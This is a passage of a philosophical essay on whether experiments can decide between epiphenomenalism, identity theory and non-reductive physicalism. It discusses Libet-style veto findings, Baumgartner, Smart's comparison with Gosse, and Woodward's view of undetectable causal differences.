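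Some philosophers have hoped to settle by experiment whether mental states cause bodily movements. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* describes a test proposed by Lawrence Shapiro. Experimenters would hold fixed anything that causes both a mental state and a bodily movement, change the mental state, and see whether the movement changes. But changing the mental state would also change its neural basis, as any manipulation of a mental state does.

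In *The Inherent Empirical Underdetermination of Mental Causation*, Baumgartner (2018) concludes that if mental states supervene on physical states without being identical to them, no evidence could favour a model in which mental states have effects over one in which they don't. Researchers would have to choose between the models on philosophical or practical grounds.

The epiphenomenalist's claim that brain processes cause experiences is similarly hard to test by experiment. According to *Pushing brains*, neuroscientists can show only that mental and brain events occur together. They would occur together whether brain processes caused experiences or were identical to them.

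### What each finding would mean for each view

The table compares five views with three possible findings. "Higher-level causation" is the view that a decision has effects of its own even though it isn't identical to the neural state that realises it. "Local epiphenomenalism" here means the testable claim that neither awareness nor the brain process that goes with it helps people veto actions.

| View | Stopping has unconscious precursors | Stopping occurs without awareness | Awareness improves stopping |
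|---|---|---|---|
| Libet | Damaged: he denied that a free veto develops unconsciously | Slightly damaged: some stopping needs no conscious veto, though other cases might | Slightly supported: he expected awareness to matter, but the veto could still have unconscious causes |
| Identity theory | Untouched: a conscious decision is a brain event and can have earlier causes | Untouched: other brain events can stop movements too | Untouched: rival views predict the same figures |
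| Higher-level causation | Untouched: a decision can have causes and still have effects | Untouched: not every stop has to come from a conscious decision | Untouched: the neural basis alone could produce the improvement |
| Local epiphenomenalism | Slightly supported: the precursors might stop the action directly, but they might also work through a conscious decision | Supported for those cases: people stopped without awareness | Damaged: awareness or its neural basis contributes, if other explanations have failed |
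| Classical epiphenomenalism | Untouched: it holds that physical events cause every veto | Untouched: it never required experience for stopping | Untouched: the neural basis of awareness does the work |

Studies of brain activity before choices to delay already provide some evidence for the first finding, and studies using hidden stop signals provide limited evidence for the second. Researchers haven't yet established the third for urges.

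If they did, local epiphenomenalism about vetoes would be false, at least for the kind of veto they had studied. The experiment would not refute classical epiphenomenalism, because a classical epiphenomenalist could accept the result and say that the experiment had identified a useful brain process.

Experiments can also support or weaken local claims about other kinds of action. Kozuch describes a study by Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale in which circles placed around two equal discs made one look bigger than the other. When people reached for a disc, the width of their grip matched its real size much more closely than their conscious judgement did. This supports the claim that conscious vision doesn't guide the grip, although the interpretation is disputed. The claim would have lost support if the illusion had changed people's grip as much as their judgement.

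The three findings don't support the classical view, because it is consistent with any result. Identity theory is also consistent with all three. Ukachoke, who thinks that experiences have effects, agrees that research on the timing of intentions doesn't directly address whether consciousness has any.

Evidence could still have some bearing on classical epiphenomenalism, however. The usual argument for it relies on causal closure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a substantive empirical claim. But to find evidence against closure, researchers would have to measure and predict the activity of nerve cells, not just count how often people stop.

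### Choosing without an experiment

In *Sensations and brain processes* (1959), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended the identity theory. He thought experiments could show that sensations depend on the brain rather than the heart or liver, but he wrote that "no conceivable experiment" could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism.

Smart compared epiphenomenalism to a theory of the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse. Gosse held that the earth was created about 4000 BC, with eroded cliffs and with fossils already in the rocks. No evidence can count against this, because everything would look just as it does if the theory were true. Smart thought scientists were right to reject it anyway, because it leaves millions of facts unexplained, such as why there are pterodactyl bones. Epiphenomenalists have a similar problem, since they need many special laws that link complicated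 brain processes to sensations. Identity theorists don't need these laws, because they hold that sensations are brain processes.

Simplicity is a good reason to prefer identity theory if the two theories are otherwise equally plausible. Smart made the argument conditional on there being no convincing philosophical case for dualism, and someone who accepts the argument about Mary, the scientist in the colourless room, thinks there is one. The comparison with Gosse is also somewhat unfair. Geologists can explain why pterodactyl bones have the shape they do, but saying that pain is a brain process doesn't explain why that process hurts. Pauen's objection about memories and records is a stronger reason to reject epiphenomenalism.

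### Is an undetectable difference a real one?

If no experiment could distinguish these views, one might say that they don't differ. Woodward takes a similar position on higher-level causes. He denies that a model in which a decision causes a movement represents a different causal structure from its epiphenomenalist rival. As Baumgartner points out, Woodward's position would make the debate between epiphenomenalists and non-reductive physicalists meaningless, and there would be no reason to design experiments to settle it.

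Gosse's theory is a good counterexample to the general principle. No evidence could distinguish a world with a long history from one created recently with all the signs of that history. Yet there is a real difference between them, because pterodactyls lived only in the first. Similarly, if someone cries out in pain, it seems to be a real question whether the pain helped cause the cry, even if the person's brain and behaviour would look the same either way.

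The principle is more plausible applied to the dispute between identity theory and higher-level causation. Both sides agree that the brain realises the decision and that the finger would have moved if the person had decided differently. Part of their remaining disagreement may be about how to use the word "cause". The disagreement with dualists is harder to dismiss as verbal, because it concerns whether experiences are anything more than brain processes.

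The difference doesn't matter for some practical purposes. Suppose that training people to notice their urges led them to stop 80% of them instead of 50%. Someone who wanted more self-control would have the same reason to take the training whether the experience stopped the urges, N stopped them, or the experience and N were the same thing. A classical epiphenomenalist could also recommend the training, because it would make N occur more often.
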